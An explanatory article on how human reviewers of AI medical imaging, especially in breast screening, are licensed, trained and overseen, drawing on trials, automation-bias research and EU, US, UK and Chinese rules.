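# Human review of AI medical imaging: how reviewers are licensed, tested and overseen

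## What a human reviewer of AI imaging does

Medical imaging includes X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans, ultrasound, photographs of the retina and other pictures of the body. The person who interprets these images is called the reader. Most readers are radiologists, doctors who specialise in imaging, though some health systems also train radiographers (the staff who operate the machines) or dedicated graders to do this. Many hospitals now run artificial intelligence (AI) software on the same images, mostly neural networks trained on large collections of past examinations. The software can mark a suspicious spot, score the likelihood of disease or draft part of the written report. A reviewer is a reader whose task includes accepting, changing or rejecting this output.

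The reviewer's job is clearest in breast screening, where programmes examine millions of women without symptoms, readers follow a fixed procedure, and researchers have tested AI in randomised trials.

### One mammogram, from machine to result

A mammogram is an X-ray examination of the breast. In the United Kingdom, a radiographer takes two views of each breast, and two readers then decide whether the woman should come back for further tests, a practice called double reading. If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel reviews it and decides. The woman then receives either a normal result or a recall. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

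In double reading, reviewers spend nearly all their effort on images from healthy women. Fewer than 1% of British screening images show signs of cancer, according to a Cambridge University announcement reported by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (张, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*). The announcement marked the start of EDITH, a trial that will compare ordinary double reading with two AI-assisted arrangements. The trial aims to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025).

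Software can enter this sequence at several points. In its most limited role, it sorts the worklist so that a reader opens the most suspicious examinations first. Every image still gets its usual reading, and only the timing changes. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises practices against using this sorting software for diagnosis unless they have made an informed decision to go beyond its intended purpose.

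Software can also mark findings by outlining a suspicious area or attaching a score, which the reader sees while looking at the image. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations on stored images, covering about a million screening examinations. Only two of the studies used marks and scores purely as an aid. Their results suggested that this may help readers find more cancers, but the estimate was too imprecise to confirm this.

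The software's score can also determine how many people read an examination. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, one radiologist read examinations that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the software's marks only for scores of 8 and above. One of EDITH's two AI arms works in a similar way. One reader checks examinations with low scores, two readers check those with high scores, and very high scores always lead to arbitration. The readers know the software's result before they decide.

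EDITH's other AI arm replaces the second reader. An expert reads first, the software looks for cancers the expert may have missed, and disagreements go to human arbitration. Some simulated versions skip arbitration and recall any woman whom either the radiologist or the software flags. Arbitration offsets some of the labour saved by replacing a reader, and Sossavi and colleagues warn that the work may simply move there. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish simulation on 249,402 mammograms, found that accuracy held up when the software replaced the first reader, but that the programme detected slightly fewer cancers when the software replaced the second.

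In the GEMINI study, the software did not replace any human readers. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram without seeing the software's result. If they decided against recall but the software had flagged the mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the suspicious regions marked.

In the most automated designs, known as autonomous AI, software clears normal images without a human reviewer. In the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, this removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from human reading, and some designs also automatically recalled the women with the highest scores, again without a reviewer. EDITH rules this out by requiring at least one person to read every image. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) also states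 that at least two experts make the final decisions about cancer detection. This is hard to reconcile with the low-score route, where one reader's judgement of "normal" appears to be enough.

The software's newest role is drafting the report, which applies more to hospital radiology than to screening, where the result is usually a yes or a no. The software proposes sentences, and the radiologist edits and signs them. When the American College of Radiology wrote its practice parameter, no company was marketing a model that produces a complete interpretation for patient care in the United States. A draft also changes the task of checking. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation makes people less likely to work out an alternative reading for themselves.

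### How a reading goes wrong

Sensitivity and specificity describe the accuracy of a reading, whether a person or an AI does it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reading flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) recommends measuring them by testing one group of patients known to have the condition and a separate group known not to have it. The second group should resemble the patients whom doctors refer, since other conditions can mimic the disease.

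Nobody knows at the time of screening which women have a missed cancer, so researchers wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) did this for the 105,934 women in the MASAI trial. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with ordinary double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These results are good, but they measure the software and radiologists together, so they do not show how often a radiologist corrected the software or was misled by it.

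That second possibility is called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) warn that automation bias may get worse when a radiologist is tired or a department is short of staff.

Relying too heavily on AI leads reviewers to make two kinds of mistake. A commission error means accepting a wrong finding, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. An omission error means missing something because the software did not mark it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces this distinction to 1997 work by Parasuraman and Riley on people and automation. Omission errors may be harder to resist, because there is no mark for the reader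 to examine and reject. *MDEF-AI* proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of taking a missing alert as evidence that the patient is well. It predicts, from theory rather than measurement, that this habit will strengthen as clinicians come to trust a system more.

### Five kinds of approval

Several bodies vouch for parts of this arrangement, and their terms are easy to confuse.

| Term | Who gives it | What it covers | Example |
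|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A public authority | A person's legal permission to practise | A US state medical board licenses a physician |
| Certification | A professional board or training body | A person's having met a standard | The American Board of Radiology certifies a radiologist |
| Credentialing | A hospital | A clinician's qualifications for named tasks | A hospital checks a radiologist's training before allowing her to read mammograms |
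| Accreditation | An outside body | A facility's having met a standard | The American College of Radiology accredits a mammography clinic |
| Device authorisation | A regulator, or a body it recognises | A product's permission to be on the market | The mammography software Transpara has US authorisation and a European CE mark |

In US mammography law, "certification" means the approval of a facility, not of a doctor, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A clinic must be accredited before it can obtain the certificate it needs to operate lawfully. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also authorises medical devices, explains in *Facility accreditation and certification* that accreditation can come from the College or an approved state body.

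The Royal College of Radiologists cautions that the British conformity mark on a device does not necessarily mean that the device is clinically effective where a hospital plans to use it. A medical licence is not evidence of skill with any particular product. The American College of Radiology tries to address this with its "qualified end-user", a licensed practitioner who could read the image unaided and has training in judging the software's output. But completing that training does not show how often a given reader notices a given product's mistakes.

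### How many cancers remain missed

A short formula shows why that record would matter:

> cancers still missed = examinations × prevalence × AI miss rate × (1 − error-catching rate)

Prevalence is the share of the people examined who have the disease. The AI miss rate is one minus the software's sensitivity. The error-catching rate is the share of the software's errors, here missed cancers, that the reviewer corrects.

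Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 6 in every 1,000 have cancer and the software misses 10% of cancers. The software then misses six of the 60 women with cancer. If the reviewer catches half of those, the other three receive a normal result despite having cancer.

The 10% is only an illustration, and real figures vary widely. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of software working alone and found a sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%. At that sensitivity, the software would miss 16 of the 60 cancers, and eight would still be undetected after the same reviewer had finished.

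The answer also depends on which cancers one counts. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, the newer version of a commercial product gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers were probably invisible on the earlier image, but the gap still suggests that many of the same cancers are difficult for both software and radiologists to detect. A reviewer who detects 80% of all cancers unaided may therefore catch far fewer than 80% of the ones the software misses.

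Because prevalence is low, most of the software's flags would be false alarms. With the pooled figures from Ciurescu and colleagues, the software would flag about 800 of the 10,000 women, and only 44 of those would have cancer, so the reviewer would get constant practice at dismissing false alarms. The 9,200 women the software did not flag would include 16 with cancer, or one in about 575. A reviewer who accepted all of those negative results without looking would be right more than 99.8% of the time but would catch none of the missed cancers.

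### Why a licensed reviewer is supposed to make the output safe

Hospitals and regulators often treat a qualified person's review as the safeguard that makes AI output fit to use. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The reviewer could make the diagnosis unaided.
2. The reviewer keeps that ability.
3. The reviewer notices when the AI is wrong.
4. The reviewer has the time, information and authority to override it.
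5. Someone would notice if the reviewer stopped doing so.

Therefore the reviewed output is safe to act on.

A licence and specialist training are mainly evidence for the first premise, and only as of the day the reader qualified. The second premise concerns years of later work, during which the software may take over more of the search for abnormalities. The third does not follow from the first two, because a radiologist who would spot a small tumour on an unmarked image may miss it after seeing a low score from the software.

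The fourth premise depends on the employer as much as on the reader. Many programmes want AI because they are short of radiologists, and the same shortage limits the time radiologists have to check it. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, clearly give the radiologist authority to accept or overrule the software's findings without explaining the decision in the report. This protects the reader's independence, but the report may then contain no trace of an override, which makes the fifth premise harder to satisfy. The American College of Radiology says only that practices "may" monitor how often readers override or modify the software's results. Waiting for harm to reveal a problem is slow, because a missed cancer can take years to surface.

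Even when a trial shows that women do at least as well with AI-supported reading, a hospital still needs to know which errors its radiologists catch, because the result applies to the combination of software and readers that was tested. In the MASAI trial, Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for being no worse. But performance can differ between versions of the same product. In the Norwegian study, the older version gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer one to 93.5%. Ciurescu and colleagues found that accuracy varied so much between studies that they advise each programme to validate the software locally before using it. When a hospital installs a new version or gives the software to less experienced readers, the old trial no longer settles whether the pathway is safe,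 and the hospital relies on its reviewers to catch any errors the change introduces.

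## The legal duty to have a competent reviewer, and who qualifies

The European Union's AI law will require hospitals to put competent people in charge of imaging software, but that duty does not apply yet. The United States and the United Kingdom rely mostly on older rules about who may practise medicine or report an X-ray. All three largely leave hospitals to decide whether a particular reader is good enough.

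### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Imaging software falls into this class if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. In May 2026, legislators provisionally agreed to revise the Act but keep medical devices in this class, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Three of the Act's articles concern the people who use the software.

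| Article | Who must act | What it requires | Applies to imaging AI from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Manufacturers and hospitals | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, with new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Manufacturers | A product that people can oversee effectively | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Hospitals and clinics | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | 2 August 2028 |

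Article 14 is mainly a rule about product design. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the product must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
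- interrupt the system safely.

For mammography software, this might mean that the manufacturer tells readers which cancers the product tends to miss, explains what a score of 8 means and lets a radiologist recall a woman whatever her score.

The manufacturer must enable readers to remain aware of automation bias, but nobody has to show that readers resist it, and a warning on the screen might be enough. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce, and that the Act's focus on manufacturers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a manufacturer cannot control how many mammograms a hospital gives one reader at the end of a shift.

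The Act describes automation bias broadly, as "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) paraphrases as overtrust. Under this wording, a reader who accepts every normal result without looking at the images shows automation bias even if the software makes no mistakes.

Article 14 sets no minimum number of reviewers for medical images, so the Act lets each breast screening programme choose whether to use double reading. The article does set a minimum for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

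The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not define the competence needed to read a mammogram with AI or name a profession, so on its wording alone, a hospital could choose a radiologist, a radiographer or a family doctor. But the article leaves other duties under national law in place, so a country's existing rules on who may interpret medical images still apply.

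"Authority" and "support" concern whether a reviewer has the power and time to overrule the software. A hospital that appointed an expert but gave her only a few seconds per examination would arguably breach Article 26. Nobody knows how strictly regulators will interpret "support", because the duty does not yet apply.

Article 26 also requires hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum would be far too short for breast screening, because many interval cancers appear more than six months after the screen. By then, the hospital could have lost the record of what the software showed the reader.

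### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's regulation *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026) amended the AI Act but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. For AI in medical devices, it delayed the start of both articles by a year, to 2 August 2028. The better-known date of 2 December 2027 applies to other high-risk uses, listed in Annex III of the Act.

Because of the postponement, hospitals will use imaging AI for a long period before these duties apply. In a 2024 survey of 572 members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% already used AI in clinical practice, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice*.

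Some products will stay outside the rules even after August 2028. The high-risk rules will cover software already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private clinic that bought mammography software in 2027 and never installed a major update could keep using it with no duty under Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, manufacturers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Whether this deadline applies to a public hospital depends on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

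The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which covers "AI literacy", the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The original article required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. They must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort rather than achieve a result. A hospital could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some of its radiologists learned little from it.

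Clemente García-Hidalgo, a doctor at a hospital in Murcia, Spain, argues that even real AI literacy would fall short of clinical competence. AuntMinnieEurope reports his point that radiologists may understand why software can fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner without knowing how to check whether their own software is failing. He wants staff to prove their competence by auditing a product their department uses. An audit is a more practical test than attending a lecture, but many hospitals lack the databases and statistical expertise to do one, and Europe has no agreed standard for it. Auditing is also a different skill from reviewing, because someone who finds that a product misses 15% of cancers across a thousand cases can still overlook the next cancer it misses.

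Articles 4, 14 and 26 set no minimum number of training hours or cases and require no examination. The European Commission may fill part of this gap, because the Omnibus requires it to write guidelines on Article 26. Those guidelines could explain what competence means in radiology, but they would not have the force of the Act.

Another amendment could narrow Article 14. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify cases in which medical device law, or another product law, already gives equivalent protection. It may then limit the matching duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act. The Commission could therefore reduce the manufacturer's duty to enable oversight under Article 14, but it could not use this power to release hospitals from their duty to assign competent people under Article 26.

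In *Medical AI at Risk* (March 2026), the campaign group Health Action International opposed a plan in the European Parliament to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists products that the Act mostly leaves to the laws of their own sectors. The group warned that AI devices would still be labelled "high-risk" but would lose any meaningful duties attached to that label. The plan failed, and MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, reports that member states' governments secured their preference for applying the AI Act and device law side by side.

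The association now hopes to achieve this through a separate revision of device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. Taylor Wessing notes that the revision would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The Parliament's health committee has since kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. If legislators moved medical devices to Section B, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to them directly. The hospital's duty would be especially hard to replace, because device law mainly regulates manufacturers.

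### Product labels and state licences in the United States

In the United States, the FDA authorises the product and a state board licenses the person who uses it. Each authorisation specifies the product's intended use. Federal rules for software that detects or diagnoses disease on images also require the labelling to describe the intended user and the training they should have.

These descriptions vary a good deal. Transpara is intended to help physicians who interpret screening mammograms. OsteoDetect, which marks wrist fractures on X-rays, is intended for a broader group. When the FDA authorised it in 2018, the agency named clinicians in primary care and emergency medicine among its users. That year the FDA also authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no clinician has to confirm from the image, so that practices without an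 eye specialist can offer the test. The FDA has therefore accepted users who could not make the diagnosis themselves.

A device's label restricts the manufacturer far more than the doctor. Federal law largely leaves the regulation of medical practice to the states, and a physician may generally use an authorised device in ways its label does not cover.

A state medical licence normally covers all of medicine, so a medical board would not stop a family doctor from interpreting a CT scan merely because she is not a radiologist. Most limits on who interprets scans come from hospital credentialing, insurers' payment rules and the risk of a malpractice suit. Mammography is the main exception, because federal law allows only physicians with specific training and reading experience to interpret mammograms.

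Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires health care practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and to tell patients that they use it. The law allows them to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence and no other law forbids the use.

The Texas law does not require the practitioner to be a radiologist or to have any training in the software. The duty applies to records, so it clearly covers a report that AI has drafted. It applies less clearly when the software leaves an image unmarked and the radiologist writes the report herself, because AI may have influenced her reading without creating a record for her to review.

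Other state laws on human review often concern insurance. California's Senate Bill 1120, enacted in 2024, bars insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary unless a physician or another qualified professional makes the decision. The American College of Radiology identifies this as a major trend in state legislatures in 2026, with five states considering seven bills on human review of insurance denials. The bills would help patients whose insurers refuse to pay for a scan, but would not affect who reads it.

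### The College's qualified end-user

The American College of Radiology's *Model Legislative Language* (2024) is a draft law on reading images with AI, written for state legislatures to adopt. Only a "qualified end-user" could use an imaging AI device, and that person would have to check all relevant output before anyone made a decision about the patient's care. The law would prohibit the hospital from pressuring the reviewer to change a judgement.

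To qualify, a person would need a physician's licence, the ability to read unaided and training in the particular device.

The licence requirement does little to separate good readers from bad ones, since every practising physician has a licence. It mainly excludes other professions. The American College of Radiology loosened this restriction in its 2026 practice parameter, which uses the term "licensed practitioner". That could include a nurse practitioner, a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients. But the same document also repeatedly uses the phrase "physicians/qualified end-users", so it is unclear how far the College meant to extend eligibility beyond physicians.

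The ability to read unaided is the most demanding requirement. The practice parameter refers to the College's separate standards for each type of imaging for the details. The draft law has no such reference and names nobody to judge whether a physician has this ability. A hospital would probably rely on board certification or its own credentialing.

The draft law requires a hospital to document its procedure for device training, and the practice parameter recommends training that suits the complexity of the task. Neither sets a number of hours or a pass mark, so an hour with the manufacturer's sales team might satisfy both.

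The draft would also prohibit some uses that save time. Some stroke software alerts the hospital to a suspected blocked artery before a radiologist has opened the scan. Under the draft, an emergency doctor who could not interpret the scan unaided would have to wait for someone who could do so before transferring the patient, even though brain tissue dies during the delay.

A wider version of the draft covers all medical AI and requires the physician to be able to perform the same diagnostic procedure without AI. A family practice where no one can read retinal photographs could not use IDx-DR under that rule, although the FDA authorised it for such practices.

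The draft law is not binding unless a legislature enacts it, and the practice parameter is not directly binding either. The parameter's preamble warns against using it to establish a legal standard of care. It cites a 2013 case in which the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat an earlier College standard as a national rule on who may perform fluoroscopy, a form of live X-ray imaging. It also cites an Arizona opinion that such guidelines can still help a court decide what care a patient was owed. A US reviewer must comply with her state's licensing law, her hospital's rules and, in Texas, the duty to review AI-created records. The College's definition matters legally only if a state or hospital adopts it or a court finds it persuasive.

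### Entitlement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the main rules on who may do what for X-rays, mammograms and CT scans are the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, known as IR(ME)R. Under these regulations, an employer gives a person formal permission, called "entitlement", to carry out a particular task. The employer, often an NHS trust, must have written procedures that identify who holds each role.

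Interpreting an image, which the regulations call evaluation, is one of the tasks that need entitlement. The employer must ensure that someone records an evaluation of every patient's exposure. The person who does it must have adequate training, and the employer must keep a record of it. The regulations list training subjects but do not require a set number of images or an examination.

Reviewers in this system do not have to be doctors. A reporting radiographer registers with the Health and Care Professions Council, the profession's regulator, and takes postgraduate training in interpreting certain kinds of image. The employer then entitles her to report those images, and the entitlement may cover, for example, adult limb X-rays but not chest X-rays. Trained radiographers also work as readers in breast screening.

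The College's draft law would bar anyone who is not a physician from using imaging AI. But a British radiographer who reads mammograms every week may have far more practice than a US physician who reads them occasionally, so a reviewer's record of performance is a better measure of competence for this task than their profession.

IR(ME)R does not cover magnetic resonance imaging, ultrasound or retinal photographs, which do not use ionising radiation. It also allows employers to entitle someone to report chest X-rays without considering how well that person works with a particular AI product. Employers largely decide whether "adequate training" includes training in the software.

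Autonomous AI is "not currently permissible" in Britain, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026). The paper does not name the rule that forbids it, but IR(ME)R assigns evaluation to people whom an employer has entitled to do it, which appears to exclude software.

It is less clear who is responsible for errors. The College reports little case law on failures of healthcare AI, and says some of its members expect a clinician always to bear part of the blame. It wants a government commission on AI in healthcare to lead a national debate on liability. That commission's proposals appeared in September 2026 in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). They are recommendations, so they do not by themselves change who may report an image.

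### Three hard cases

Suppose a nurse practitioner at an urgent care clinic examines a wrist X-ray that the software has left unmarked, sees no fracture and sends the patient home. Many US states allow nurse practitioners to interpret diagnostic tests, and the Texas statute covers any practitioner who stays within the scope of their licence. The FDA's description of OsteoDetect's users would not obviously exclude her. The College's draft law would exclude her, but its practice parameter might accept her if she could read the X-ray unaided. In Britain, whether she qualified would depend on whether her employer had entitled her to evaluate wrist X-rays.

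The danger depends partly on whether a radiologist also reads the X-ray. If one reads it the following morning, a missed fracture may delay the patient's care by a day. If the clinic has cancelled that second reading because it trusts the software, the nurse is the last person who can catch the error.

A general physician in a district with no radiologist has a full licence, so he meets the part of the College's definition that excludes the nurse. He may be able to recognise severe pneumonia on a chest X-ray but not a small tumour, so he could qualify for one finding and not for another on the same image. The College's definition does not distinguish between findings. An employer in Britain could entitle him for a limited task, and under Article 26 a European hospital would decide for itself what competence was "necessary".

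These rules can be hard to apply to teleradiologists abroad, even excellent ones. US states generally require a licence from the state where the patient is, so a radiologist in India who reads scans from Ohio would normally need an Ohio licence. But within the EU, telemedicine follows the law of the country where the provider is established.

A radiologist who reads for twelve hospitals may encounter twelve AI products, or several versions of the same one, with different scores and weaknesses. The College's definition would require her to train in each of them. Article 26 would require each hospital to give her enough authority and support, which is harder when she is not on site to ask why the software rejected an image.

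### Whether to accept less expert reviewers

The argument for wider eligibility is that where there is no radiologist, requiring one may mean that nobody reads the image. The World Health Organization accepted this reasoning for tuberculosis in 2021, when it advised that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in screening people aged 15 and over. Anyone the software flags then has a further test, usually of sputum, to confirm the disease.

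If the alternative is no screening, even a software result that no expert has reviewed could save lives. As a rough example, suppose a clinic X-rays 1,000 people, 50 of whom have tuberculosis, and its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The software flags 45 of the people with tuberculosis and 285 of those without it. The clinic therefore needs 330 sputum tests to find 45 cases, and it misses five.

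Adding a physician with little training in chest X-rays does not necessarily improve this result. He might spot one or two of the five missed cases, but he might also dismiss correct flags. If he dismissed one in five correct flags, nine more people with tuberculosis would go home without a sputum test, bringing the total missed to as many as 14. Letting him override the software protects patients only if he is right often enough. A clinic could reduce the risk by letting him refer extra patients but not cancel the software's flags, though Article 14 assumes that an overseer can disregard any output.

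The safety argument against wider eligibility is strongest where experts are available, because a less expert reviewer would replace someone who might have caught more of the software's mistakes. Once the law allows remote clinics to use less expert, cheaper reviewers, large city hospitals also have a financial reason to use them. A rule could limit this by requiring proof that no radiologist is available within a reasonable time, but "available" is difficult to define when radiologists can read scans remotely.

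A hospital cannot assume that AI will give its radiologists time to check less qualified colleagues' work, though supporters of wider eligibility sometimes hope it will. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists reports that 56% of radiology departments have so far seen no effect of AI on their workload and 37% have seen an increase. Those figures come from departments' own accounts, and newer software may save more time.

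The consequences of a missed case should also affect who may review. If the software misses tuberculosis, the patient may return within weeks because the cough persists. A woman with early breast cancer usually has no symptoms, and after a normal mammogram she may not have another for two or three years. The same level of skill could therefore be acceptable for tuberculosis triage in a clinic with no radiologist but too low for breast screening.

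## Permission specific to AI: China's training rule and Japan's responsible radiologist

China and Japan have both written rules specifically for people who use diagnostic AI. In 2017, China required doctors to train for six months and pass an examination before using such software, but it repealed the rule in 2022. Japan's radiological society asks each hospital to put one radiologist in charge of its imaging AI, and the national insurance system pays some hospitals more if they do.

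### China's 2017 rule

China keeps a list of "restricted" medical techniques, which hospitals may use only under certain conditions. The 2015 list, *限制临床应用的医疗技术（2015版）*, put AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment among techniques that officials considered safe and effective but difficult and risky. The same group included stem-cell transplants and proton radiotherapy.

In 2017, China's health ministry set conditions for 15 restricted techniques. Its document on diagnostic AI, *人工智能辅助诊断技术管理规范（2017年版）* (2017), or "Management Specification for AI-Assisted Diagnosis Technology", covered software that had a major influence on care, for example on the choice of treatment or the decision to do an invasive test. It did not cover diagnostic equipment with AI built in, so a lung-nodule detection program could need trained users if a hospital bought it separately, but not if it came inside a CT scanner.

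A doctor needed all of the following to use the software:

- a practising certificate covering the relevant specialty;
- at least five years' clinical experience in that specialty;
- at least six months' training at a centre chosen by the provincial health authority, with 20 or more hours of theory and 20 or more AI-assisted diagnoses under a supervising doctor;
- a pass in the centre's final examination.

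The specification did not define the content of the examination. A centre could have tested whether doctors noticed wrong AI results, or given them a written exam on how neural networks work.

Doctors could skip the training if they had 15 years of clinical work, the senior rank of associate chief physician and at least 300 AI-assisted diagnoses of their own in the previous five years, with no serious adverse event. They had to meet these conditions before the ministry issued the rule, so only early users could qualify. A record free of adverse events is weak evidence of skill, because it takes time to discover a missed tumour.

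Training centres had to be top-grade hospitals that had made at least 100 AI-assisted diagnoses a year for five years. Each needed at least two supervising doctors of associate chief rank or above. A supervisor could qualify with ten years in the specialty instead of 300 AI-assisted cases, so some supervisors may have had little more practice with the software than their trainees.

These numbers are very low for radiology. Twenty cases in six months is less than one a week, while a radiologist may read 20 scans in a day. They look more like requirements for surgeons, and the ministry used much the same template for operations. A 2022 notice from Inner Mongolia's health commission (内蒙古自治区卫生健康委员会), *转发国家卫生健康委办公厅关于印发国家限制类技术目录和临床应用管理规范（2022年版）的通知*, reprints the national rules for transplanting insulin-producing cells. Those rules also require six months' training and 20 hours of theory, and they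 excuse doctors with 15 years' experience and enough past cases. A surgeon can learn a lot from each of five transplants, but a radiologist learns little about the software's mistakes from a normal scan that it correctly labels normal.

### Two doctors for every case

The 2017 rule also required at least two doctors, each with five years' experience in the specialty, to decide each case and issue an opinion. The software's result could not serve as the final diagnosis, which a qualified clinician had to make.

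A second doctor helps most when the two read the scan separately. If each catches half of the software's errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only a quarter. But the specification did not require separate reading. Two doctors who discuss the same scan with the same reassuring score on the screen may make the same mistake, and a junior doctor may defer to a senior one. In that case, the pair could miss nearly half the errors while using twice as much of doctors' time.

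Hospitals also had to keep a database, follow up patients and report the data from every case. That is manageable for transplants, but a hospital that ran software on 200 scans each working day would have had to report about 50,000 cases a year.

The database could have been valuable because authorities were to assess doctors partly on how often their diagnoses proved correct. That is closer to a measure of performance than anything in the EU AI Act. But a doctor can score well by agreeing with accurate software. To find out how often she corrects its errors, a hospital would need to compare the software's output, her decision and the eventual diagnosis in each case. The specification required hospitals to keep case data but did not require them to make this comparison.

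### What 20 cases can teach

Twenty cases are probably enough to learn where the software puts its marks, what its scores mean and how to reject a result. They offer much less practice at catching errors. If the software is wrong in one case in 20, and its errors are independent of one another, then:

> expected number of errors = 20 × 0.05 = 1
>
> chance of seeing no errors = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

A further 38% of trainees would see exactly one error, so about three-quarters would see one or none. A trainee would need 59 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

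So few errors also make it impossible to tell good reviewers from poor ones. A doctor who catches only half of the software's mistakes has a 50% chance of a perfect record if she sees one mistake. Over 300 cases, the number in the exemption, she would expect to see 15, and her chance of catching them all would be about one in 33,000. A test based on 300 cases could therefore expose a weakness that a 20-case test would usually miss. The exemption did not include a test, though, and its only standard for those cases was that nothing had gone seriously wrong.

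For missed cancers in breast screening, an assumed rate of one error in 20 is too high. With the pooled accuracy figures used earlier, software working alone would miss 16 cancers in 10,000 examinations. A doctor who trained on 20 ordinary screening mammograms would have about a 3% chance of seeing at least one missed cancer, and after 300 mammograms the chance would still be only 38%. False alarms are more common, and she could expect one or two in her first 20 cases.

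Even these figures depend on somebody recognising the error. If the software and the supervising doctor both miss a small tumour, the trainee will count the case as a success.

A centre could solve both problems by using old cases with known outcomes and choosing ten in which the software had been wrong. The 2017 rule allowed this but did not require it. Such practice would show trainees what the software's mistakes look like, but it might not protect them from automation bias in a busy clinic.

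### How China dropped the rule

On 30 March 2022, the ministry, by then called the National Health Commission, replaced the restricted list and repealed the 2017 notice and its 15 specifications. The new list, which the Inner Mongolian notice also reprints, has 12 techniques. It keeps "AI-assisted treatment", which it defines as surgery with a robotic system, but drops AI-assisted diagnosis.

The commission said it had revised the list in light of how hospitals were using restricted techniques, and to strengthen supervision during and after their use. Cisema's *China Clinical Application Management on Restrictive Medical Technologies* (2022), a consultancy's summary, adds that the 2017 specifications had fallen behind current standards after the commission issued new general measures in 2018. Both explanations apply to the whole list, and the commission's notice gives no separate reason for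 removing AI-assisted diagnosis. The removal therefore does not show that officials had come to consider the software safe or the training useless.

The removal also left room for local rules. According to Cisema, the commission took five techniques off the national list and told each province to decide whether to restrict them locally. Two provincial-level authorities made these choices:

| Technique removed from the national list | Anhui | Chongqing |
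|---|---|---|
| Skin grafts from donors | Restricted | Not restricted |
| Heat treatment of deep tumours | Not restricted | Restricted |
| Surgery for skull and face deformities | Restricted | Restricted |
| Combined skull and jaw surgery for mouth and face tumours | Restricted | Restricted |
| AI-assisted diagnosis | Not restricted | Not restricted |

AI-assisted diagnosis is the only one of the five techniques that neither Anhui nor Chongqing kept, but other provinces may have decided differently. Anhui's choices appear in 安徽省卫健委's *关于印发安徽省限制类技术目录和临床应用管理规范（2022年版）的通知* (2022), which says experts reviewed all five techniques. Chongqing's list is in 重庆市卫生健康委员会's *关于调整重庆市限制类医疗技术目录的通知* (2022).

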